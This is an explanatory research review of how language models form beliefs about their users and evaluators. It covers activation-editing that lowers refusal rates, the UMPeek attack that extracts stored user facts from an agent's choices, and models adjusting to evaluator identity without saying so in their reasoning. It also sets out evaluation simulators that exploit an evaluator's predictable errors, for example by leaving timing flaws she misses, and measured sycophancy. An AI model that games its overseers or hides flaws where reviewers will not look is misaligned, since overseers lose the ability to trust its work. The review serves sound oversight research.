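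These results show that something in the activations affects the recommendations, but it may not be an estimate of the user. Mentioning a playground game is a sign of the user's age, but it also introduces a topic, and a model may recommend children's movies because of the topic alone. Yan, Wu and Le acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Belief Self-Distillation

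*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from a language model's answers about its user, which the paper calls the model's beliefs. The method uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, and leaves both unchanged.

1. Ask. After each conversation, the researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it gives each option. They vary the wording and the order of the options and average the results.
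2. Compress. The teacher processes the conversation without the questions. A matrix A turns its activations at one layer, h_T, into a user vector of 128 numbers: v = A h_T. This is a 32-fold compression.
3. Write. The student receives a question about the user but not the conversation. A second matrix, B, turns the user vector into a change in the student's activations: h_S′ = h_S + B v.
4. Train. The researchers compare the student's answer with the recorded one and adjust A and B to bring the two closer together.

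The training loss is:

L = E[ D(b ‖ b̂) ], where D(b ‖ b̂) = Σₖ bₖ log(bₖ / b̂ₖ)

Here b is the recorded set of probabilities, b̂ is the student's, and E averages over conversations and attributes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose that, after processing a conversation, the model assigns an 80% probability to the user being skeptical of AI and 20% to the user trusting it. If the student assigns 50% and 50%, the loss is about 0.19 (using natural logarithms). If it assigns 70% and 30%, the loss falls to about 0.03. The student gets all its information about the conversation from the 128 numbers, so they must contain whatever it needs to match the recorded probabilities.

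Training used about 50,000 texts from real chats and from prompts written to get around safety rules. The questions covered 13 attributes, five of them social and demographic, such as gender and income. The other eight included the user's intent, trust in AI, tolerance for AI errors, and whether the user wanted the truth or only confirmation. Several of these would be useful to an author trying to get flawed work past a reviewer.

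The compression lost little information. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes recovered the model's answers from the user vector with a macro-F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.70 from the full activations. The researchers then edited the vector to change one answer at a time, for example from "skeptical" to "trusting". The table shows how often the model's answer changed to the intended one.

| Model | Editing the user vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
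|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the edits also changed an average of 37% of the model's answers about the other 12 attributes. The 78% is a best case, because the researchers reported each method at its most effective strength. It measures the model's answers about the user, in the same multiple-choice format as in training, rather than how the model treats the user.

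In a separate experiment, Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but 62% after the researchers edited its estimate of the user's intent from adversarial to benign. Applying random vectors or editing its estimate of the user's gender each lowered the rate to 87%, so about 11 points of the drop could have come from any disturbance of this size. The remaining 25 points are good evidence that the estimate of intent affects how the model treats the user.

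In the same experiment, the model barely distinguished some of these attributes. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance for errors and a friendly style were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. A reading of "trusting" may therefore mean little more than that the model has classified the user as harmless.

### Reading a false belief correctly

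Belief Self-Distillation recovers what the model believes about the user, which may be false. Holmov and colleagues never used the users' true attributes, so their scores measure only agreement with the model's answers. Someone who used the method to profile people could recover the model's belief accurately and still be wrong about the person.

Many of the guesses are probably defaults. The average user vector corresponded to a middle-income European man with no political leaning, and Llama-3.1-8B classified the user as university-educated in 94% of conversations. The questions may also create some of the beliefs they are meant to reveal. A model asked to choose a continent will usually choose one, even if it would not otherwise have estimated where the user lives.

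Probes can also fail because their training examples are too easy. The researchers trained some probes on prompts in which the user stated an attribute outright, such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated request. These probes scored a macro-F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 there, though they had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test. Still, a dashboard that works well on stated or staged cues may be close to useless in an ordinary chat.

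A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed a more flexible approach in *LatentQA*. They trained a second language model, the decoder, to answer plain-language questions about the first model's activations. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders of this kind to answer questions such as which nationality the model assigns to the user.

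The researchers compared the decoder's answers with the model's *revealed belief*, which they inferred from its behavior. If someone asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan. On real conversations, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, while asking the model directly gave the right answer 56% of the time. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time. That figure comes only from conversations in which two test requests revealed the same belief, so it may be too high for conversations in general. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) reports a later method that beats LatentQA and also reveals information that models leave out when asked, such as their use of a secret hint.

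Researchers at Anthropic later developed a method that describes activations without needing a question about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone, with higher rewards for more accurate reconstructions. The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, based on cues that did not justify it. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in another language. Because the descriptions sometimes contain false details, the researchers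 checked their conclusions by other means.

### User models kept in memory

A personalized agent may store its user model as saved messages, a written profile or a list of numbers. Developers often compress the user's history, which prevents an attacker from extracting the original words but does not fully protect privacy. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that an outsider can still infer what the agent has stored from the choices it makes.

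UMPeek is an attack on an agent that stores facts about its user, for example that the user is vegetarian. The attacker is someone who ordinarily deals with the agent, such as a collaborator or a service provider. They cannot see the agent's memory or ask about it, and can only make normal requests.

1. The attacker asks for a restaurant recommendation without mentioning diet. The agent suggests vegetarian places, so the attacker forms the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian.
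2. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the agent makes the same kind of choice again.
3. The attacker changes the task, for example by asking the agent to arrange catering. A vegetarian menu supports the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy one counts against it.
4. The attacker keeps the hypothesis only if there is enough evidence for it and none against it.

The attack resembles inferring an auditor's suspicions from the files she opens, except that the attacker can set up new situations in which rival explanations predict different choices. With about 15 follow-up requests in each case, UMPeek scored an F1 of 0.651 when it based them on earlier answers, but only 0.281 when it followed a fixed sequence.

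Over a larger set of tests, covering four benchmarks and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619 and the best rival attack scored 0.100. The gap exists partly because several of the rivals were built to extract stored text. On commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, UMPeek averaged 0.500 with at most three requests, and the best rival averaged 0.180. The users in these tests were invented, and the researchers tested only facts they had confirmed each service had stored. The scores therefore measure how easily a stored fact leaks, but not how much of a real person's history would leak.

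Checking each response for private information did not stop the attack, because no single response had to contain any. UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much with one such defense, and about 90% as much with another, as it did with neither. A defense that withheld choices affected by the user model was more effective, but it made the agent less useful, because a personalized agent is meant to adapt its choices to the user.

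An attacker could learn about an overseer's views without ever dealing with her. For example, if an assistant remembers her views on code and also handles requests from the people whose code she reviews, those people could learn something about her standards from the assistant's choices.

### Adapting to a user without saying so

Models can adapt to who the user is without mentioning it. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied Claude Code, a coding tool that puts the user's email address into the text the model receives. They gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 identities, including well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary members of the public.

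With the well-known AI figures, Claude reported slightly less confidence that it would act as it had said (by 1.4 percentage points) and that it could solve hard problems (by 1.5 points). It also graded other responses 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effects were much larger for a few people. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence in its own actions fell by 5.0 points. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with her name than with ordinary names, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

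The models' written reasoning seldom revealed this. In the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues found that Claude's reasoning referred to the user's identity in 118 of the 14,066 trials they checked (0.84%), though for some trials they had only a summary of the reasoning, which could have omitted such references. With reasoning turned off, the drop in confidence with well-known AI figures was still at least 80% as large, so most of the drop did not depend on written reasoning. In the comparison across models, GLM-4.6 referred to the user in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was an exception among recent models.

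An overseer who relied on reading a model's reasoning would therefore miss most of these effects. However, the effects are small, and the model was given the user's email address and, in the main experiment, a name and professional background, so it did not have to infer who the user was from behavior. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalization affects people over time, likewise covered only attributes that users had stated and left the effects of inferred attributes to future research.

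### When the user is an evaluator

If the user were an evaluator, the most useful parts of a user model would be what she can check, what she already believes and what she tends to approve. Choi and colleagues point out that an accurate user model can help an AI system earn approval honestly, by adapting its answers to the user, or dishonestly, by exploiting gaps in her judgment. They suggest asking whether a fully informed user would endorse the adaptation. A code reviewer would probably welcome a longer explanation of an unfamiliar library, but she would not endorse an agent's decision to leave a file unrepaired because she seemed unlikely to open it.

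*User awareness in frontier models* comes closest to testing this. The researchers invented 32 employees of AI companies and varied only the description of their work. When an employee was described as testing AI models for misaligned behavior, Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 3.82 percentage points, or by 1.70 points with reasoning turned off. In this case the model often mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and for some of the invented employees it did so in 48% of its responses.

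A model that reports less confidence to a safety evaluator may simply be more careful. The experiment did not test whether the model's work became worse in ways the evaluator would miss. In a small pilot, models also judged whether transcripts showed cheating on a task, and the user's identity had no detectable effect on their judgments. The researchers suggest that identity may not have an effect on objective questions that the model already answers well.

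Some evidence suggests that models represent what a grader will reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of Claude Mythos Preview's activations during training contained reasoning about grading that the model had not written down. In a simplified setting, they also edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and used the result to change which responses the model treated as likely to earn a reward. Neither finding shows that a model had estimated what a particular human evaluator knew.

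Other evidence concerns users who may be less able to check an answer. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3, both now old models, answered some questions less accurately when a short biography described the user as less educated. The difference was significant on questions chosen to exploit models' weaknesses in truthfulness, but not on the others. This pattern would be expected if the models took less care when nobody was likely to notice an error, but also if they imitated the answers they associate with less educated people. The result does not distinguish between these explanations.

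*Language Models Model Us*, a forum post, argues that a system needs a good model of a listener's beliefs to keep up a sophisticated deception, because the listener would stop trusting it if it said something unbelievable. That seems right for a long deception, but o3 succeeded in persuading people whose views it had no access to, which suggests that a short deception may require much less knowledge of the listener.

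A direct test would be to give a model the same coding task many times, edit its estimate of how closely the reviewer checks, and count the flaws it leaves where she is unlikely to look. None of these studies ran that test. Belief Self-Distillation provides much of what it needs, since its attributes include trust in AI and tolerance for errors. But the directions for those two attributes are almost the same as the one for benign intent, so an edit that made the reviewer seem less demanding would also make her seem more harmless. Researchers would then have trouble telling which change affected the code.

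## Training an AI against an evaluator it can predict

A model could tailor its work to an evaluator without estimating her beliefs during any conversation. Training rewards it for whatever she approves, including flawed work she approves by mistake, so it may learn to produce such work as well as work that meets her standards. Developers could also model her beliefs themselves to reduce the harm from her mistakes.

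### Two ways to answer an evaluator's questions

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, so that people can choose a plan whose predicted results look good. Some plans would tamper with the cameras, and the recordings would look fine whatever had happened. The system might take the tampering into account in its predictions, but nobody watching the predicted video could tell. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* is how to train the system to report such facts when someone asks.

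One approach is to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions, on cases simple enough for people to judge correctly. Suppose the cameras film a diamond in a vault. People judge from each video whether the diamond is still there, and the reporter is rewarded when its answer matches theirs. Two kinds of reporter would earn full reward: a *direct translator*, which reports what the system itself has inferred about the diamond, and a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

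*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator may be an automated grader. It also distinguishes honest answers, which the system considers the most likely, from truthful ones, which are correct. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes be honest but wrong. An evaluation simulator may be right most of the time, but it is dishonest whenever it gives the evaluator's likely answer in place of its own.

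### An evaluator who is wrong in 5% of cases

Suppose a system judges whether each of 1,000 programs is correct and earns a point whenever its answer matches the evaluator's. The evaluator is wrong about 50 of the programs. For simplicity, assume the system can always determine whether a program is correct.

Suppose an evaluator judges whether 1,000 programs are correct, and a system is scored on how often it agrees with her. Fifty of the programs contain a timing flaw, which makes a program fail only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. She misses all 50 flaws and makes no other errors. An honest system disagrees with her about those programs and scores 95%, as it would for any other 50 errors. An evaluation simulator scores higher if it can predict her errors. In this case it learns to answer "correct" for programs with timing flaws and scores 100%. Training that favors high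 scores will favor the simulator, even though all of its extra points come from calling flawed programs correct.

Now suppose her errors are random, perhaps because she sometimes clicks the wrong button. She is still 95% likely to give the right answer for any program, so the right answer is also the best prediction of her answer. The simulator therefore gives the same answers as the honest system and scores 95%. If it imitated her error rate by answering wrongly on 50 programs chosen at random, its expected score would fall to 90.5%.

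Real errors probably lie somewhere in between, as in the middle rows of this table.

| The evaluator's 50 errors | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| She misses all 50 timing flaws | 95% | 100% |
| She misses 30 timing flaws and makes 20 random errors elsewhere | 95% | 96% |
| She misses 20 timing flaws and makes 30 random errors elsewhere | 95% | 95% |
| All her errors are random | 95% | 95% |

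In the third row, she is wrong about 40% of the programs with timing flaws and only about 3% of the others. Simulation gains nothing from this pattern because she still catches most timing flaws. With yes-or-no questions, a simulator does better only if it can identify cases where she is more likely to be wrong than right. Rotating evaluators would therefore help only if they missed different things.

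A coding agent that writes the programs could exploit weaker patterns in what the evaluator misses. If a timing flaw takes a lot of work to repair, a 40% chance that she will miss it may make it worth leaving in.

### Two theorems about evaluation simulators

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let x be what the system observes, such as the text of a program. Let Y be the right answer and J the evaluator's answer. The system earns 1 if its answer matches J and 0 otherwise. The evaluator's mistakes are *learnable* if, for some question and some x in training,

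argmax_y P(J = y | x) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | x)

Here argmax_y gives the answer y with the highest probability. In words, the answer she is most likely to give differs from the one most likely to be right.

Theorem 5.1 states that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every *robustly capable* system is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. A system is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under all the conditions in question. Reward depends only on matching the evaluator, so when her answer differs from the correct one, the system earns the most reward by giving hers. An earlier theorem shows that a system this capable must have an accurate model of its environment, so it believes the correct answer.

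Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. If the training method does not favor one system over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. For example, developers might train only on programs short enough for the evaluator to judge perfectly. An honest system and a simulator would both score 100%, and their answers would differ only later, on long programs with flaws the evaluator cannot find.

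Both theorems assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, that every question is unambiguous, and that the system is never mistaken about what it observes directly. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the best way to answer depends on the circumstances and that an answer affects only the reward. Even then, it holds for almost all such environments, not all of them.

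Two of these assumptions leave out important cases. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI's model of the world and the person's have the same variables. This avoids the problem of learning to translate between the two models, which *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies as the core difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge. Theorem 5.1 also leaves out systems that change what the evaluator believes, for example by writing a persuasive explanation of their code.

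Neither theorem shows that any existing system is an evaluation simulator. Theorem 5.1 is about systems that maximize reward perfectly, and a system trained in practice might never learn the pattern behind a rare kind of error. The theorem also counts a system as dishonest if it gives a single dishonest answer, so the simulator in the example would count as dishonest despite answering honestly about 95% of the programs. The simulator would not need to represent the evaluator's mind, because a system that had simply learned to pass programs with timing flaws would behave the same way, even if it did badly on theory-of-mind tests.

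Theorem 5.2 shows only that a simulator is possible, not how likely it is. That depends on whether real training is indifferent, which there are reasons to doubt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can correct some of their errors. If the simplest rule available to a system is to report what it knows, training may well produce an honest system.

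But simulation could be the simpler rule. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a proposal to rule out human simulators by rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A simulator could get around this by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any possibility consistent with the video. Its answers would be hard to predict but still reveal nothing about the diamond. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating directly, then so is this trick.

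The theorems cover only training that depends on a system's behavior, but developers can also examine its activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In one task, a model answering as Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those in its training data.

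The models therefore still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. But they had at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers had created the errors. Probes may also face a version of the problem in Theorem 5.2. If people supply the training labels, a probe might detect the model's estimate of what people believe, which would match the truth on every question those people can check. The experiment did not test for this.

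### How often models side with a mistaken user

Sycophancy means shifting an answer toward the view the model attributes to the user. It is the closest behavior to evaluation simulation that researchers routinely measure in real models. In most tests the user states the view, so the results show how readily a model adapts to a belief, but not whether it could have inferred that belief.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight recent models 200 questions with reasoning turned off. After the first answer, a scripted user pressed three times for a particular alternative. The table shows how often models endorsed the alternative at the end if they had not done so at first.

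| What the user pressed for | Endorsed at the end |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue rules out | 6.4% |
| An exact figure for something nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes at least four clues to rule out | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

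Models rarely conceded when they could easily check the user's claim. On the harder puzzles, they conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not. Most of these concessions were probably not dishonest in Friedl and colleagues' sense, because the model had no right answer to withhold.

Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna with maximum reasoning. Claude conceded no puzzles or equations in 548 conversations, and GPT-5.6-Luna conceded none in 648. With reasoning off, they had conceded 19.2% and 12.5% of the harder puzzles. Claude ran out of space on some of the largest problems, and its concession rate fell by only 7.8 percentage points on the harder puzzles it finished in both settings. Reasoning helped less with personal choices, which have no right answer. Claude's endorsements fell from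 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6-Luna's stayed at about 90%.

The user's arguments made little difference. Simply repeating the alternative succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.9% for fallacious arguments and 13.2% for emotional appeals. Of the models that eventually agreed, 84% first did so after a single push. This suggests that the models responded more to the user's position than to the arguments for it.

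Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested whether a model's judgment of a person differs from what it tells that person. They gave seven models 200 Reddit posts describing personal conflicts. Each model first commented on the post as someone else's story, then replied to it as if the user had written it. When a model had judged the writer to be in the wrong, it withheld that judgment from the user in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama-3.3-70B) of cases. Changes in the opposite direction were much rarer.

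This design comes closer to detecting an evaluation simulator because it compares two answers from the same model. But the first prompt asked for an evaluation and the second contained only the post, so some models may have left out a judgment because nobody asked for one. Adding information about the user's mood widened the gap for most models, by 17 to 25 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the models, the effect was strongest when the user was lonely or distressed.

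A more detailed model of the user can have a similar effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, so some of the increase came from having any personal conversation in context and did not depend on knowing this user's beliefs.

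### Where sycophancy comes from

A common explanation is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and training on these ratings teaches models to agree. Theorem 5.1 would imply something similar if raters consistently favored agreement. Recent evidence only partly supports this explanation.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models for sycophancy at each stage of training. Instruction tuning, the stage before preference training, teaches a model to imitate example answers. By the end of it, every model's sycophancy score on all three tests was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In some cases the increase came later. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 79.6%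 of the time after instruction tuning, 81.8% after preference training and 93.5% in its final version.

These results suggest that models learn much of their sycophancy by imitating text, before any evaluator scores their answers. Ratings could still contribute indirectly, because instruction-tuning examples may come from other models trained on ratings. The tested models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might respond differently to preference training.

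Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences and found that people favored the more agreeable of two answers slightly more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But the collections differed greatly on mistaken claims about morality and relationships. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a collection designed to cover diverse values, preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. A model trained on the Chatbot Arena preferences could learn to exploit this error through flattery, which training on Community Alignment would reward much less.

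Automated evaluators can introduce the same bias. The researchers trained a small Llama model against AI judges whose instructions either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points, a modest effect given that the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Values chosen at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

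### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

Models trained on human feedback have misled raters into overestimating the quality of the models' work, according to research cited in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025). Lang and Forré propose that developers model the evaluator's beliefs to interpret her feedback correctly.

Lang and Forré's main example comes from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched videos of its attempts and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because this looked like a grasp from the camera's position. Ordinary training treats this as approval of what the hand did, so it rewards hovering in front of the ball. Lang and Forré would treat it as approval of what the evaluators believed the hand had done, and so reward grasping.

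Their mathematics uses *features*, which are properties of the system's behavior that matter to the evaluator. Let R list how much she values each feature. The matrix Λ records which features each behavior really has, and the matrix E records which features she believes she is seeing. Then:

G = Λ(R)

G_O = E(R)

G is the true return, meaning how good each behavior is by the evaluator's own values. G_O is the feedback she gives. If developers know E and G_O, they can solve the second equation for R and substitute the result into the first.

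Suppose there are two features, grasping and hovering, and an evaluator gives these scores to three videos.

| Video | What the hand did | What she believed it did | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grasped the ball | Grasped the ball | 1 |
| 2 | Hovered in front of the ball | Grasped the ball | 1 |
| 3 | Hovered, filmed from the side | Hovered | 0 |

In the first two videos she believed she was seeing a grasp, so both scores show that she values grasping at 1. Those scores are consistent with any value for hovering, because she never believed she was seeing it. The third video shows that she values hovering at 0. The developers can then infer that the behavior in the second video deserves a 0, even though she gave it a 1 and never found out that she was wrong.

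Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the feedback determines the true return. The condition is:

ker(E) ∩ V ⊆ ker(Λ) ∩ V

V is the set of values for R that the developers consider possible, and it must be a linear space. The kernel of a matrix, written ker, is the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero. The condition therefore means that any change to R that leaves the feedback the same also leaves the true return the same. With only the first two videos, changing the value of hovering would leave the feedback the same but alter the return for the second video, so the model is incomplete until the third video is added.

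The same problem arises in code review. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of code, one of which has a security vulnerability that she does not notice. Her scores contain no information about what she thinks of vulnerabilities, so a developer could infer values for her that reward vulnerabilities. Adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability that she does notice solves the problem, even though she still misses the first one. The method can therefore work when an evaluator often misses a kind of flaw, as long as she sometimes notices it.

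The main objection to the method is that it requires too much knowledge. Developers who knew Λ would already know which programs had vulnerabilities, and would hardly need an evaluator to look for them. Lang and Forré accept that nobody will have an exact model of an evaluator's beliefs, but they prove that a less exact model is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model can. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, which might contain the relevant features without anyone having to list them.

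Developers could represent the evaluator's mistaken beliefs by prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of the model that might have similar blind spots. Lang and Forré describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it experimentally.

### Telling the model who is evaluating it

Evaluation-Conditioned Training, proposed by Harris and colleagues, requires less detail about the evaluator. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator and its weaknesses, so the model can learn that some answers earn reward only from weak evaluators. In effect, the method deliberately trains an evaluation simulator. When the model is in use, the prompt describes an evaluator without those weaknesses, so that the model simulates a better one.

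In the main test, the model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| User's answer | Reward if the model says "correct" | Reward if the model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When s was above 1, agreeing with a wrong answer got a higher reward than correcting it. Without a description of the evaluator, the model could not predict which response would get the higher reward. If all values of s were equally likely, the two responses would get the same reward on average, so training would not push the model to stop agreeing.

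The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters nine times under each condition, then tested it with a label that set suggestibility to zero, lower than any value in training. After ordinary training, the rate of false agreement was 47.9% and accuracy was 51.5%. After training with accurate descriptions, false agreement was 21.6% and accuracy was 73.8%. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions so they no longer matched the rewards, false agreement was 47.6%, so the benefit came from the content of the descriptions and not merely from the extra text.

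The runs behind this average differed widely. In three of the nine, the method failed and the model kept its original tendency to agree. If false agreement in those three stayed near its starting rate, it must have averaged roughly 10% in the other six. A developer using the method would therefore have to check each trained model, which is easy for addition but much harder for work that the evaluators cannot judge.

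A second experiment trained a Llama model on political answers, each labeled as having a progressive or conservative slant. When then asked for unbiased answers, the model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 82.0% for the original model before any of this training. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the damage from the slanted data. An AI graded the answers, and it was closely related to the model that had written the training answers, which may have affected the result.

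Theorem 5.2 is also relevant to this method. Many rules could fit the evaluators described in training but differ on what an ideal evaluator would approve. The right extension is obvious for addition, but for a complex program the model might simulate an evaluator that only sounds strict, and keep hiding flaws that such an evaluator would miss.

### How much access each approach needs

Of these approaches, exploiting an evaluator takes the least knowledge of her beliefs. In the example with timing flaws, the simulator needs only a record of her verdicts, which training supplies automatically, and some way to recognize the programs she gets wrong.

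Lang and Forré's method requires knowing what the evaluator believed about each program. Her eye movements would be a poor source, since eye movements barely reveal whether a reader has understood a paragraph. Developers have an advantage over an outside observer because the evaluator is on their side and they can ask her. She cannot report a flaw she has not noticed, but she can explain what she thinks the program does, and the developers can compare her explanation with what it does. But asking may prompt her to look again and change her mind, so the beliefs she reports may not be the ones behind her original verdict.

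A mistake in the belief model can lead the method to reward the behavior it was supposed to correct. Suppose developers have only the first two robot-hand videos and wrongly record that the evaluator recognized the hovering in the second. Her score of 1 would then seem to show that she likes hovering, and the method would reward it.

Evaluation-Conditioned Training needs only a general account of how each evaluator goes wrong. In the addition test this account was exact, because the researchers had invented the evaluators and set their suggestibility by formula. Real developers would have to find out how their evaluators go wrong. If they described an evaluator as thorough when she in fact missed timing flaws, the model could learn that thorough evaluators approve such flaws. The test also included many evaluators who rewarded the truth more than agreement. If a developer's evaluators all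 had the same blind spot, the model would have no such contrast to learn from.

Probes like those of Mallen and colleagues don't require an account of the evaluator's beliefs, as long as her labels are right on the easier questions. They do need access to the model's activations, which its developer has but an outside auditor may not.

Developers who know enough about a weakness to describe it may also be able to fix it directly, for instance by giving the evaluator a tool that detects timing flaws. Belief models and descriptions are more useful for known weaknesses that developers cannot fix, such as a lack of time. Errors that nobody has noticed are harder to deal with, because developers cannot describe them, while training can still reward a system for exploiting them. A model that stood in for the evaluator, as Lang and Forré suggest, might find some of these errors, but developers would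 have to trust its account of her beliefs and would have little to check it against.

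## Independent judgment when one AI models many overseers

An organization worried about one overseer's mistakes can have several overseers vote. The vote helps only if the overseers are independent, a word people use in three senses: the party being judged has not influenced the verdict, the overseers do not share their errors, or nobody can predict the verdict in advance. An AI system that deals with every overseer could influence them all, and could also lead them to make the same errors. Its ability to predict their verdicts does no harm by itself.

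### Influence, shared errors and predictability

A judge who is free from influence must still listen to the parties. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out that a fair hearing requires a judge who is open to persuasion, but that the decision must still be the judge's own and should not depend on which side has the better advocate. They tested AI models as judges on 15 appeals on which the original judges had disagreed. The advocates were also AI models, some more convincing than others, and Suttle and Lillis measured how much the decisions depended on the advocate.

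A similar test would work for code review. Someone could keep the program the same, vary the agent's description of it, and see whether the reviewer's verdict changes. Some change is desirable, because a good description may point out something real that she would have missed. But a change is a bad sign if the description is merely longer or more confident.

Whether members share errors is a property of the panel. Two members' errors are independent if

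P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong)

If two reviewers are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong 9% of the time. They may both be wrong more often than that, even if they have never met and nobody has tried to influence them, because they took the same course and it did not cover timing flaws. An author could also mislead each reviewer about something different and leave their errors independent.

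A judge who treats like cases alike becomes predictable to anyone who knows the facts and her past rulings. To be less predictable, she would have to treat some like cases differently. A coin toss is unpredictable and free from influence, but nobody would want one to decide a case. An overseer can still usefully keep secret what she chooses to inspect. An auditor who picks files at random gives a company a reason to keep all of them in order, but picking her standards at random would punish honest work.

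As the first section explained, predicting an overseer does harm when the overseer makes predictable mistakes that the party being overseen can use to win approval without improving its work. An overseer may also be predictable in harmless ways. If an agent expects a reviewer to reject any program without tests, it will write some, which improves the program. But if it also expects her never to open the second file, it can leave flaws there.

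### Condorcet's jury theorem

The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, is the classic argument for panels. Suppose an odd number of members, n, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. Then:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2

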